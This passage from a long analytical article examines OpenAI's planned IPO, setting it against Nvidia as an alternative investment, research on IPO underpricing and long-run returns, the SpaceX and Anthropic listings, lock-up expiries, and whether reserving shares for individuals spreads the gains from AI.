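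How well Nvidia protects an investor depends on why OpenAI fails. If Anthropic or Google takes its customers, their demand for computing moves with them. Nvidia would keep much of that demand, though Google relies heavily on its own chips. If people and businesses want less AI than the industry has planned for, both investments would lose money. OpenAI could even succeed in a way that hurts Nvidia, by running more of its work on the chips it has ordered from Broadcom and AMD.

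On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's missed targets, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, and CoreWeave and other data-centre companies also dropped. Nvidia lost about $280 billion of market value that day, more than six times what its OpenAI shares are worth, but news of its late filing came out at the same time. The Straits Times' account, from Reuters, links Nvidia's fall to the filing and the other companies' falls to OpenAI, while Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes Nvidia's fall to both. It is therefore not known how much of Nvidia's loss was due to OpenAI.

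Even with these links, Nvidia is the safer investment. If OpenAI became worthless, its shareholders would lose everything they had invested. An Nvidia shareholder would probably lose a fraction of the investment, because Nvidia would still have other customers and a large profit. Jagielski's advice reduces the investor's risk but still leaves them betting on the same boom in AI spending.

### Waiting, buying indirectly and the publisher's interest

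Other Motley Fool articles on the IPO, published between April and June, discussed passing on the shares, waiting, and buying indirectly. Passing makes sense for someone who thinks OpenAI is a weak business or can't judge it. Waiting suits someone who likes the business but wants audited accounts or a lower price.

Buying indirectly is for people who already want to own part of OpenAI. An interviewee in a guide by the personal finance magazine Money recommends starting with OpenAI's suppliers, which benefit from its demand for computing. Nvidia is an obvious choice, but its shareholders would get very little of OpenAI's possible gains because only about $13 of every $1,000 in Nvidia shares represents its March investment in OpenAI. If OpenAI tripled in value, that $13 would grow by $26, and the rest of the return would depend on chip sales.

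Suppliers such as Nvidia do better when OpenAI spends more, even if OpenAI never makes a profit, but OpenAI's shareholders need the spending to pay off. In a price war between AI developers, Nvidia could prosper for years from the computing bills that keep OpenAI unprofitable. Nvidia is the more logical investment for someone who believes that AI will keep growing but doubts that OpenAI will profit from it.

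The Motley Fool has a financial interest in the comparison. It discloses that it owns and recommends Nvidia shares, and its main business is selling stock picks to subscribers. Its advertisements have long featured Nvidia, showing what $1,000 would have become if invested when its Stock Advisor service recommended the stock in April 2005. Readers can learn little about the publisher's typical pick from one of the best investments of the century.

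The holding is a weak reason to reject Jagielski's advice. One article is unlikely to move the share price of a company worth trillions, and readers can check his numbers against Nvidia's accounts. The subscription business may influence the articles more. In April, most readers could not buy OpenAI shares, but anyone with a brokerage account could buy Nvidia. A publisher that sells stock picks has good reason to end an article about OpenAI by recommending a stock its readers can buy.

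## How individual buyers have fared in IPOs, including SpaceX and Anthropic

Even for an investor who prefers OpenAI to Nvidia despite OpenAI's losses, the return depends heavily on whether they get an allocation at the offer price or buy once trading starts.

Suppose a company sells its shares at $20, they open at $30, and three years later they trade at $27. Someone who got an allocation has made 35%, while someone who bought at the opening price has lost 10%.

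The exchange sets the opening price by auction. Before the first trade, it collects orders to buy and sell and finds the price at which the most shares can change hands. Lock-ups prevent most holders from selling at that point, so eager buyers have to bid high. Anyone who places a market order agrees to pay the auction price, whatever it turns out to be. Buyers can set a maximum price with a limit order, but they may get no shares.

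Investors who receive shares at the offer price usually gain on the first day. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025), a set of tables by University of Florida finance professor Jay Ritter, covers 9,181 American IPOs from 1980 to 2023. On average, the shares closed their first day 18.9% above the offer price.

### The winner's curse

An investor who orders shares in every IPO can't count on earning the first-day gain of nearly 19%. In 1986 the economist Kevin Rock explained why, using an idea called the winner's curse. Buyers often get the most shares in the IPOs that few other investors wanted.

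Suppose two companies each sell shares at $10. On the first day, the stronger company's shares rise to $12 and the weaker company's fall to $9, so the average gain is 5%. An individual who can't tell the companies apart orders $1,000 of each. Professional investors have studied both and order only the stronger one.

Suppose an individual orders $1,000 of shares in each of two IPOs, and the stronger company's shares rise 20% while the weaker company's fall 10%. Investors order four times as many shares in the stronger company as are on sale. If the banks cut every order equally, the individual gets $250 of shares and gains $50. Few people want the weaker company, so the individual gets the full $1,000 and loses $100. Overall, the individual loses $50 on $1,250 invested, or 4%, even though the average IPO gained 5%.

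The individual receives a quarter of the order for the stronger company and all of the order for the weaker one, so the gain on the stronger company has to be four times the loss on the weaker one for the individual to break even. The weaker company's shares fall 10%, so the stronger company's have to rise 40%. The average first-day gain across the two would then be 15%.

Rock used this to explain why offer prices are so low. Companies need ordinary investors' money to sell all their shares, and those investors would stop buying if they kept losing, so banks have to set offer prices low on average. In Rock's model, uninformed investors earn only what a riskless investment would pay, after accounting for how many shares they actually get.

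Coakley, Instefjord and Shen (2007) studied 562 Chinese IPOs from 1996 to 2001, when a lottery allocated shares in oversubscribed offerings. This let them calculate how much of each offering an ordinary applicant could expect to receive. The median return was 116% before accounting for the odds of getting shares and 0.51% afterwards, so someone who applied for every offering would have earned almost nothing.

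The American evidence is less clear. Hanley and Wilhelm (1995) found that institutions also ended up with overpriced offerings, even if they knew more than individuals did. That casts doubt on Rock's claim that professionals leave the bad offerings to the public. Banks may expect their regular clients to take weak offerings along with strong ones. But individuals still do worse than the published average if they receive a larger share of what they order in weak offerings than in strong ones.

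For individual investors in OpenAI's IPO, getting every share they ordered could therefore be a sign of weak demand from institutions. The company had trouble finding private buyers at a $1.25 trillion valuation in the autumn. If institutions are just as reluctant at the IPO, the banks might fill individuals' orders completely.

### Returns over three years

Most individuals don't get an allocation, and many who do keep the shares for more than a day. Ritter therefore also calculates three-year returns from the first day's closing price.

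| IPOs from 1980 to 2023 | Number | First-day gain | Three-year return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | 18.9% | 19.4% | −20.2 points |
| Profitable | 5,307 | 13.3% | 34.0% | −12.7 points |
| Unprofitable | 3,874 | 26.6% | −0.6% | −30.5 points |
| Profitable, sales above $100m | 3,002 | 11.6% | 40.3% | −3.0 points |
| Unprofitable, sales above $100m | 1,011 | 18.5% | 26.6% | −2.3 points |
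| Unprofitable, sales below $100m | 2,863 | 29.5% | −10.2% | −40.5 points |
| Sales of $1bn or more | 835 | 9.6% | 32.2% | −1.8 points |

*Three-year returns start from the first closing price. Sales are for the year before the IPO, in 2024 dollars.*

The average IPO fell about 20 percentage points behind the stock market, a gap Ritter converts to 5.4% a year. Measured from the offer price instead, the average IPO returned 36.5%, about 3 points less than the market. Buying at the offer price was therefore worth a great deal, but even an investor who could get equal amounts of every IPO at that price would have done slightly better in an index fund.

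For companies with sales of at least $100 million, the table gives little support to the Motley Fool's argument against buying a company without profits. In that group, unprofitable and profitable companies performed about the same, trailing the market by 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively. Unprofitable companies did much worse than profitable ones overall, but about three-quarters of the unprofitable ones had sales below $100 million.

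Ritter also compares each company with an older one of similar size and valuation. Unprofitable companies with sales above $100 million fell 5.8 points behind their older counterparts, and profitable ones finished 5.6 points ahead. So a lack of profit is still a bad sign, but a much weaker one than the overall average suggests. OpenAI's sales are hundreds of times that $100 million threshold.

A few huge winners also pull up the average. Among 3,876 companies with sales of at least $100 million that listed between 1975 and 2020, the average three-year return from the first day's close was 41.7%. But 47% of the stocks lost value, about a quarter fell by more than half, and only 9% at least tripled. Buying at the offer price helped only a little, reducing the share of losers to 43%.

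Unprofitable technology companies with sales above $100 million are the group most like OpenAI. Ritter counts 417 of them, excluding those that went public in 1999 and 2000. Over three years, they beat the market by 11 percentage points measured from the first-day closing price, and by 42 points measured from the offer price.

This is the best evidence in his tables for buying OpenAI, but it leaves out the two years of the internet bubble. In those years 856 companies of all kinds went public. Their shares rose an average of 65% on the first day and lost 53% over the next three years. The 417 are a good guide to OpenAI only if AI shares in 2027 are priced more like technology shares in an ordinary year than like those in 1999.

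A famous underwriter offers investors little protection. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the banks reportedly working on OpenAI's listing, led 490 IPOs between them from 2012 to 2021. Over three years, Morgan Stanley's IPOs roughly matched the market, while Goldman's trailed it by 26 percentage points.

### How far the averages apply to a giant

Ritter's averages weight every IPO equally, so a company that raised $20 million counts as much as one that raised $20 billion. More than half of the companies had sales below $100 million. The average for all IPOs therefore mostly reflects small businesses, many of which failed to find enough customers, a problem OpenAI does not have.

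The 835 companies with sales of at least $1 billion are a better comparison. Their first-day gain was about half the overall average, and they almost kept pace with the market afterwards. On this evidence, a buyer of OpenAI should expect a smaller first-day gain than IPO stories suggest, and has no strong reason to expect to do much better or worse than an index fund over three years. But very few of those companies were worth even a tenth of the valuation OpenAI hopes for, and most were ordinary businesses at normal prices.

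Ritter has found that companies listing at more than 10 times sales tend to do worse over the long term than cheaper ones, as he told the brokerage Schwab in *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026). Companies listing above 40 times sales trailed the market by 15.4% after three years.

At $1 trillion, OpenAI would be worth about 29 times the revenue it expects for 2026, and at $1.25 trillion about 36 times. Both ratios are well above 10 but below 40, where the worst-performing group in Ritter's data begins. OpenAI would reach 40 at $1.4 trillion, the valuation it reportedly sought in the autumn before settling for less. Because investors refused to pay that much, later buyers may avoid buying at a ratio in that group.

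A very large company also has less room to grow. Ritter pointed out that Google was worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004 and more than $4 trillion by August 2026, over 140 times as much. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion and did equally well, it would be worth more than the world economy produces in a year. Buyers in 2027 could still double or triple their money, but the early gains have already gone to private investors.

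Ritter drew the more encouraging conclusion from the same history that people who missed the offer price could still do well, because most of the gains at successful companies came in the years after the IPO. Apple, which listed in 1980, underperformed the market for its first 22 years as a public company, so investors could have waited that long to buy it without missing much.

Facebook is one of the few earlier companies this well known to list at a very high valuation. It sold shares at $38 in May 2012, which valued it at about $104 billion, and individuals received an unusually large part of the offering. The shares lost more than half their value by September and didn't get back to $38 until the following summer. They later rose to many times that, making the offering an excellent investment for buyers who held for ten years.

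### Why individuals buy what is in the news

Individuals also tend to buy at a bad moment. *All That Glitters* (2008), a study of brokerage records by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, found that individuals were net buyers of shares that had attracted attention by being in the news, trading heavily or moving sharply up or down in a day.

They attribute this to how people choose stocks. Individuals usually sell from the handful of stocks they own, but when they buy, they face thousands of companies and can only consider those that come to mind. A stock that attracts attention therefore draws many more individual buyers than sellers.

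In *In Search of Attention* (2011), Zhi Da, Joseph Engelberg and Pengjie Gao measured individuals' interest in a company by the number of Google searches for it. A jump in searches predicted higher prices over the next two weeks, but much of the gain disappeared within a year. IPOs that drew more searches beforehand tended to rise more on the first day of trading and do worse later.

Barber, Odean and two colleagues found a similar pattern among customers of the brokerage Robinhood. The shares those customers bought most heavily each day trailed their expected returns by an average of 4.7 percentage points over the next 20 trading days.

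OpenAI's first day of trading will be front-page news. Friar reasonably hopes that public interest will help OpenAI as a consumer brand, but it could also cost individuals money by driving up the opening price. These studies describe averages, though, and the effect is likely to be smaller when large institutions are also trading billions of dollars of the shares.

### Square's low offer price in 2015

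Square's IPO, Friar's example of one that included ordinary people, turned out well. The payments company sold shares to some of its small-business customers at the offer price when it went public in November 2015.

Square had hoped to sell shares in its IPO for $11 to $13 each but settled for $9. That was about 40% below the $15.46 that private investors had paid a year earlier. Some of those investors received extra shares under a ratchet, a contract term that compensated them for the low IPO price. The shares opened at $11.20 and closed the first day at $13.07, a 45% gain for anyone who had bought at the IPO price.

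Square's share price fell briefly below $9 in February 2016, but three years after the IPO the shares were worth more than six times the offer price and over four times the first close. Its small-business shareholders made large gains, even though the company was losing money when it listed.

But Square's buyers paid only $9 a share, which valued the company at around $2.9 billion, or less than three times its annual sales. Even at $1 trillion, OpenAI would list at about 29 times sales. It also wants a price above its March valuation, whereas Square's buyers profited from a price well below the last private one. Friar's precedent supports setting shares aside for individuals, but it isn't evidence that they will do well at the price OpenAI wants.

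### SpaceX

SpaceX's June 2026 listing is the closest precedent for the policy. SpaceX sold $86.2 billion of shares and set aside about 30% for individuals, who ordered more than $100 billion worth, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*.

Individuals' 30% of the sale was about $26 billion, roughly a quarter of what they ordered. The shares were offered at $135, opened 11% higher and closed the first day up 19% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Someone who ordered $5,000 of shares and got the average fraction would have received $1,250 worth and made about $240 that day. Although a record amount was reserved for individuals, the allocation limited their gain more than the share price did.

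The shares then rose to a peak near $202 and fell to about $153 within weeks of the listing. At that price, a $1,000 investment was worth about $1,130 if made at the offer price, about $1,020 at the opening price, about $950 at the first day's close, and less than $760 near the peak.

All four owned the same company at the same time, and its business had barely changed since the listing. The people who lost most had bought after the shares had risen by half, while the listing was still news. Research on attention would predict this, although one stock's first weeks aren't enough to confirm it.

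### Anthropic

Anthropic's listing five months later is a closer comparison, since the company sells the same kind of product as OpenAI to many of the same customers. In its filing, Anthropic planned to reserve 15% to 20% of the shares for individuals. It first proposed a price of $70 to $78, then set it at $83 on 18 November after strong demand.

The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, 34% above the offer price, and slipped to about $107 by midday. They closed at $97.17, still about 17% above the offer price, but members of the public who bought at the open had lost 13% of their money.

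Vanda Research, which tracks individuals' trading, counted $772 million of it in Anthropic's shares at the debut, of which 53.9% was buying. Individuals therefore bought about $416 million of shares and sold about $356 million, for net purchases of only $60 million. These amounts are small next to the $12 billion to $16 billion of shares that Anthropic had planned to set aside for them. The figures don't suggest a rush to buy at any price. Some of the sellers were probably selling shares they had been allocated in the IPO, but the data can't distinguish them from traders who bought and sold within hours.

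On 24 November, three trading days after the debut, the shares fell much further, reaching a low of $75.61 and closing at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The cause was unclear. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) explains that investors often see a fall below the offer price as a bad sign, because underwriters usually set that price below what they expect the shares to fetch.

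Underwriters also tend to support the offer price. They typically sell about 15% more shares than planned. If the price falls, they buy those shares back in the market, which helps hold the price up. If it rises, they get the extra shares from the company at the offer price. This support is temporary and can't stop a heavy sell-off.

Anthropic's shares hit a low of $73.85 that week but recovered quickly, closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) reports that they had reached $121.04 by 3 December. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, puts the gain over five trading days at 46%. Most of that gain came before Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, a change that forces some funds to buy the shares.

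| $1,000 of Anthropic bought at | Value at the first close | Value on 24 November | Value on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $1,171 | $987 | $1,458 |
| First close, $97.17 | $1,000 | $843 | $1,246 |
| Opening price, $111.50 | $871 | $735 | $1,086 |
| Early peak, $115 | $845 | $712 | $1,053 |

Two weeks after the debut, every buyer in the table had made money, but the one with an allocation had gained more than five times as much as the one who bought at the opening price. Anyone who sold in a panic on 24 November would have lost money, whichever price they had paid.

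An individual without an allocation could also have bought below the offer price that day, so missing the allocation did not matter for people who were patient or lucky. But waiting doesn't always work. SpaceX's shares were still 13% above their $135 offer price after falling in June, so people waiting to buy at that price had not yet had the chance.

Investors who receive an allocation aren't always free to take a first-day profit either, because some brokers exclude customers from later IPOs if they sell within about a month. A customer who held Anthropic shares for that long to comply would have seen a peak gain of 39% become a loss and then a profit again.

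Careful buyers had some idea of what the shares might be worth. A week before the listing, two Morningstar analysts valued them at $92 each, Randall reports. The offer price of $83 was 10% below that estimate, and the opening price was 21% above it. The analysts' estimates ranged from $25 a share if things went badly to $188 if they went well. At $25, even a buyer at the offer price would lose 70%. The research firm New Constructs thought the whole company might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its value at the offer price.

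At its first close, Anthropic was worth nearly $1.8 trillion, or about 50 times its sales over the previous year. This assumes about 18.5 billion shares, the number implied by Morningstar's estimate of $92 a share and $1.7 trillion in total. A price that high relative to sales places Anthropic among the IPOs that, according to Ritter's research, have tended to do worst over three years, though few companies in that group were growing as fast.

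### How much Anthropic raised

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its IPO, less than SpaceX's $86.2 billion. It also sold $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement to companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some reports give only the IPO figure, while headlines calling it the biggest IPO ever included both sales, for a total of $107.3 billion.

A third figure, $84.6 billion, is the company's estimate, in its 10 November filing, of what both sales would raise after fees. The final price was not yet known, so the company assumed it would sell 801 million shares at about $74, the middle of the proposed range, in addition to the $26 billion placement.

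The higher price explains only part of the difference between the estimate and the result. At $83 a share, the planned 801 million shares would have raised $66.5 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling about 980 million shares, over a fifth more than the filing had planned.

This matters for OpenAI because investors can't judge a percentage reserved for individuals without knowing the total it applies to. If the 15% to 20% covered only the public sale, it came to $12 billion to $16 billion, or 11% to 15% of the full $107.3 billion. The strategic investors in the placement got the offer price without competing with the public for shares.

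### What OpenAI's buyers can learn from two listings

SpaceX and Anthropic raised expectations for giant IPOs by setting aside far more for individuals than the usual 5% to 10%. Rebecca Kacaba, who runs DealMaker, a platform for raising money online, told Randall that 30% was "the ceiling" and that 15% to 20% might become the new minimum. Her business benefits if she is right, but OpenAI would now look stingy if it offered individuals a smaller percentage than Anthropic did. If OpenAI raised $60 billion, matching Anthropic's percentages would mean setting aside $9 billion to $12 billion for individuals.

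The listings also show that shares in even very large companies can open far above the offer price. Anthropic's gap between the two prices was more than three times the average first-day gain for companies with sales above $1 billion. For individual buyers, getting shares at the offer price mattered more in those first days than any judgement about the business.

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has traded long enough to show much about long-term returns. Ritter measures those over three years, and by early December SpaceX had traded for six months and Anthropic for two weeks. In those two weeks, Anthropic's shares both lost a third of their peak value and gained almost half in five days, so the IPO would have looked like a failure on 24 November and a success on 3 December.

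Two good results for people with allocations are also weak evidence of how a third IPO would turn out. Companies choose when to list and prefer to do so when investors are enthusiastic. OpenAI has already postponed its IPO partly because the market was unsettled, so a 2027 listing would suggest that its bankers expected a good price for the company, which would not necessarily be a good price for buyers.

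OpenAI also has a weaker financial record. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents for every dollar. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Investors who were willing to pay well above the offer price for Anthropic may not do the same for OpenAI. If they don't, an allocation may be easier to get but worth less, as the winner's curse predicts.

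### When the lock-ups end

In the first months after an IPO, the share price reflects trading in only a small part of the company. Anthropic sold about 980 million of its roughly 18.5 billion shares to the public, or a little over 5%. If the other shareholders sold a tenth of their shares once they were allowed to, the number of publicly traded shares would almost triple.

Pre-IPO shareholders often have good reasons to sell that are unrelated to the company's prospects. An employee may have nearly all their wealth in one stock and want to buy a house. A venture capital fund eventually has to return money to its own investors.

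The price often doesn't adjust fully before a lock-up ends, even though everyone knows the date in advance. Traders who expect a fall can bet on it by borrowing shares and selling them, but shares are expensive to borrow when so few are available. In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Laura Field and Gordon Hanka examined 1,948 lock-ups. Prices fell by an average of 1.5% more than expected over the three days around the end of the lock-up, and trading volume rose permanently by 40%. The fall was larger for companies backed by venture capital.

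A fall of 1.5% is too small to justify waiting six months, given how much else can happen to the price. But that figure is an average of widely varying results, and it comes from companies much smaller than OpenAI. Facebook's shares, for example, fell 6% on the day in August 2012 when about 270 million of them became free to trade. When about 800 million more became free to trade that November, the shares rose by almost 13%, apparently because investors had expected heavier selling.

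SpaceX staggered the release of its locked-up shares. The last of them become free to trade after the market closes on 8 December, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026). A gradual release keeps the shares from all reaching the market at once, but it exposes early buyers to new supply repeatedly. OpenAI will probably release its shares either gradually or all at once, and its prospectus will have to give the dates.

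Most of Anthropic's institutional holders have to wait 180 days to sell their shares, and its co-founders have to wait 365. The 180-day period began when the company set its IPO price and ends in mid-May 2027. OpenAI expects to list in the first half of that year, so billions of Anthropic shares could reach the market around the time of OpenAI's IPO. That could force OpenAI to accept a lower offer price, which would help the individuals who get an allocation. It could also lead OpenAI to list before May, in which case its own lock-up would probably end in the second half of 2027.

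## Whether wide share ownership spreads the gains from AI or passes on the risk

Friar's case for reserving shares is about fairness rather than returns. When the March round closed, she told Axios that OpenAI wanted to widen access to "the economic upside" of AI. OpenAI said that day that the ARK funds would let more people "share in the upside economics" of the company. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

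- AI will create a great deal of wealth.
- Much of it will go to people who own shares in AI companies.
- Individuals have missed out so far because these companies stay private for so long.
- Reserving IPO shares for individuals will therefore spread the gains.

Critics reply that OpenAI would mostly be spreading its risk. They argue that individuals would supply money that better-informed investors are reluctant to provide, and would be hurt more than those investors if the company failed.

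### How much of the wealth would go to shareholders

Few people in this debate doubt that AI could create great wealth, but that wealth may not go to the companies developing AI. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed most of the rest to consumers through lower prices and better products. If AI follows that pattern, most people will gain far more from using it than from owning shares in the companies that develop it.

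AI could break the pattern by replacing workers instead of making them more productive. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines do more of the work, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", so ownership has to broaden. OpenAI also warned in its April policy paper that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", according to The Decoder.

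This is a good argument for owning shares in general, but a weaker one for owning OpenAI's. If AI developers compete on price, the profits could go to the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI to cut their costs. A broad index fund would hold many of those companies, so it would share in the gains from AI in a wider range of outcomes.

### The growth that came before the listing

Morningstar notes that the coming IPOs of OpenAI and SpaceX revived criticism that individuals had missed some of technology's biggest successes. The criticism is well founded. Amazon was worth about $440 million at its IPO in 1997, so the public could own it for nearly all of its growth. Large technology companies can now raise tens of billions of dollars privately, and since 2012 US law has let a company have up to 2,000 shareholders of record, instead of 500, before it must publish accounts.

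OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold, from $157 billion in October 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026. Some of that increase came from the $40 billion OpenAI raised in 2025 and the $122 billion it raised in 2026, which made the company larger without making older shares more valuable. A share held throughout would have roughly quadrupled in value, or a little less after dilution from stock pay.

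Reserving IPO shares can't give individuals any of that growth, because the offer price will already include it.

Letting individuals buy earlier would address the complaint more directly, but it would bring other risks. OpenAI has been unusually successful, and people who could invest in startups generally would also have bought many that failed. NASAA, an association of state securities regulators, has opposed loosening the rules on who can buy private shares, partly because private offerings are a common source of fraud cases.

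Early access to a small stake would have made little difference to most people. If individuals had bought 1% of OpenAI in October 2024, they would have gained nearly $5 billion by March 2026, or about $35 per US household.

### What a reserved slice would amount to

If OpenAI raised $60 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and reserved 20% of the offering for individuals, they would get $12 billion of shares, about 1% of the company. Spread over roughly 134 million US households, that is $90 each. If OpenAI then doubled in value, the average household would gain $90, while the company's other owners would gain more than $1.2 trillion in total.

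Reserving more of the IPO for individuals would not spread the gains much further, because an IPO sells only a small part of the company. Even if individuals bought all $60 billion of the shares on offer, their holdings would average about $450 per household.

The shares would also not go to every household. The poorer half of Americans by wealth held only 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, the wealthiest 1% held $28.3 trillion of these assets (FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026)) and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion (FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026)).

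If individuals' IPO shares followed the same distribution, the poorer half of households would get $132 million of the $12 billion, or about $2 per household. The Fed's figures leave out 401(k) plans, which it counts as pensions, so they understate how much ordinary savers depend on the stock market. But most 401(k) plans don't let savers put that money into an IPO.

Many people also have little to invest. In the Fed's 2024 survey of household finances, only 63% of adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, and 55% had enough savings for three months of expenses. Someone without those savings might have to sell their shares when the price is low to pay for a car repair.

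OpenAI could spread the shares more evenly by limiting how much each person can buy. With a $1,000 limit, $12 billion of shares would be enough for at least 12 million people, or about one in 22 American adults. If OpenAI followed Square's example and offered shares to its customers, the same $12 billion would come to $10 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom live outside the United States and probably couldn't take part.

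Britain tried something similar on a much larger scale in the 1980s, when the government sold state companies such as British Telecom to the public at low prices. The number of individual shareholders rose from about 3 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1991. Yet individuals' share of the British stock market fell from 28% in 1981 to about 20% a decade later, as pension funds and other institutions bought more. Many of the new shareholders held only a small amount in one or two companies.

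### Why the price decides who gains

Someone who buys shares at their full value swaps, say, $1,000 in cash for $1,000 of stock, so the company hasn't given them anything. They take a risk in the hope of a return that they could also have sought elsewhere. An IPO transfers wealth to its buyers only if the shares are worth more than the offer price. Dan Malone, an Irish financial adviser, says in *OpenAI is going public. Should you buy shares?* (Maguire, 2026) that "all that matters is what is the price that you're actually paying".

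Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. If OpenAI's did the same, individuals who together bought $12 billion of shares at the offer price would gain about $2 billion, an average of $15 per US household. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because OpenAI could have sold the same shares for more.

OpenAI therefore can't sell at the highest possible price and also share much of its past gains with buyers. Altman's reported refusal to list below $1 trillion suggests that he would choose the higher price. Buyers who pay full value still share in future growth, as Friar could point out, but they can get the same deal from any other fairly priced company.

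### The charge that individuals are exit liquidity

Critics of large IPOs often call individual buyers "exit liquidity", meaning that their money lets earlier investors sell. The critics suspect that insiders know more than the public and sell when they think the price is too high.

In 1984 Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed that managers who know more than investors have a reason to issue shares when the market overvalues the company, which makes a share sale a mildly bad sign for investors. In *Why Do Companies Go Public?* (1998), Marco Pagano, Fabio Panetta and Luigi Zingales found that Italian companies were more likely to list when investors were paying high prices for shares in other companies in their industry. After listing, the companies tended to reduce their debts rather than invest more.

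Unlike those Italian companies, OpenAI clearly needs money to invest. A company that expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 would want to sell shares even if its managers thought they were cheap, so the sale is weaker evidence of their view of the price.

The weak demand from private investors is better evidence for the critics. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* reports that the autumn round was still about $9 billion short of its reduced target at the start of December. The $12 billion from individuals in the hypothetical IPO would more than cover that gap.

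But if individuals got 20% of the shares, institutions would have to buy the other 80% at the same offer price, so OpenAI couldn't charge much more than institutions were willing to pay. This protection weakens as the percentage reserved for individuals rises, and it disappears once trading starts, when eager individuals can push the price above what institutions would pay.

### Whose shares OpenAI would sell

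Whether individual investors would literally be exit liquidity, meaning buyers who let insiders cash out, depends on who sells the shares. In an IPO, a company can issue new shares and keep the proceeds, or existing shareholders can sell some of theirs and keep the money. Many IPOs include both. In Facebook's 2012 IPO, for example, insiders supplied more than half of the shares sold.

OpenAI hasn't said which shares it would sell. Friar called the IPO "another fundraise", which suggests that most would be new shares. The proceeds from those would go towards computing and other costs. But once the lock-up ends, insiders can sell to the public whether or not they sold shares in the IPO.

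Overpriced shares cost buyers money even if no insider sells. Suppose a company has 10 shares worth $8 each, but investors will pay $10.

- If two shareholders each sell one share at $10, the buyers lose $2 per share and the sellers gain it.
- If the company sells two new shares at $10, it receives $20 and is worth $100. Each of its 12 shares is then worth $8.33. The buyers have lost $1.67 per share, and the existing shareholders have gained $3.33 between them without selling anything.

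New shares are a better deal for buyers than existing ones because part of the buyers' money stays in a company they now partly own. But the existing shareholders gain either way, so the price matters more than whether the shares are new.

Insiders can also sell too early. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to institutions at a valuation of $500 billion. By autumn 2026, those shares had more than doubled in value on paper. Employees know their company well, but many sell for personal reasons, and their buyers can make large gains.

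### Choice, exclusion and small stakes

Defenders of the policy point out that nobody has to buy. An adult can spend $1,000 on a holiday or lottery tickets, and it would be odd to stop them from buying shares in a famous company that publishes audited accounts. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to keep individuals out of the IPO. It is weaker for people whose index funds buy OpenAI shares automatically, and it doesn't show that buying is wise.

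Excluding small investors from the IPO would protect them from direct losses, but if OpenAI succeeds, it would also leave the gains to people who were already rich. Nor would it fully protect ordinary people from a collapse, because institutions invest many of their pension savings.

A small, diversified holding limits losses. Someone who invests $500 can lose no more than that, and gains $1,000 if OpenAI's share price triples. But a stake small enough to lose safely is also too small to change the owner's life, which weakens the claim that selling shares to the public spreads the gains from AI.

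In theory, a worker who fears that AI will replace them could buy shares in AI companies as insurance, because the shares might rise as the job disappears. To make up one year of a $60,000 salary from the gains, they would need to invest $30,000 in OpenAI and see it triple. Few people could afford that, and if OpenAI failed because of a wider recession, they might lose their savings and their job together.

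American households are also heavily exposed to AI already. Stocks made up a record 33% of their wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Buying OpenAI shares adds to that exposure for people who already have most of their savings in the stock market. A broad fund would be a safer first investment for someone who owns no shares.

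### The Foundation's stake

OpenAI already has one large shareholder that is meant to serve the public. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company's board, received about 26% of the shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Assuming only the March round has diluted that stake, it is now about 22%, worth roughly $280 billion at the autumn valuation. The public doesn't have to pay for this stake, which is more than 20 times the hypothetical $12 billion for individuals.

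The Foundation has promised to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and making society more resilient to AI. But nobody outside it has a right to any of the money, and its directors decide which causes to support. It will probably have to sell shares to pay for large grants. If individuals bought those shares, their money would go to charity instead of to early investors, but they would take the same investment risk.

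### A public wealth fund

OpenAI has also proposed a way to reach people who can't afford shares. The policy ideas it published on 6 April 2026, two days before Friar's CNBC interview (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026)), included a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, "including those not invested in financial markets". The fund would own AI companies and other businesses, and could pay its returns to citizens. This would avoid two weaknesses of the IPO plan, because people wouldn't have to buy anything or depend on a single company.

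OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves open who would pay for the fund. It calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them.

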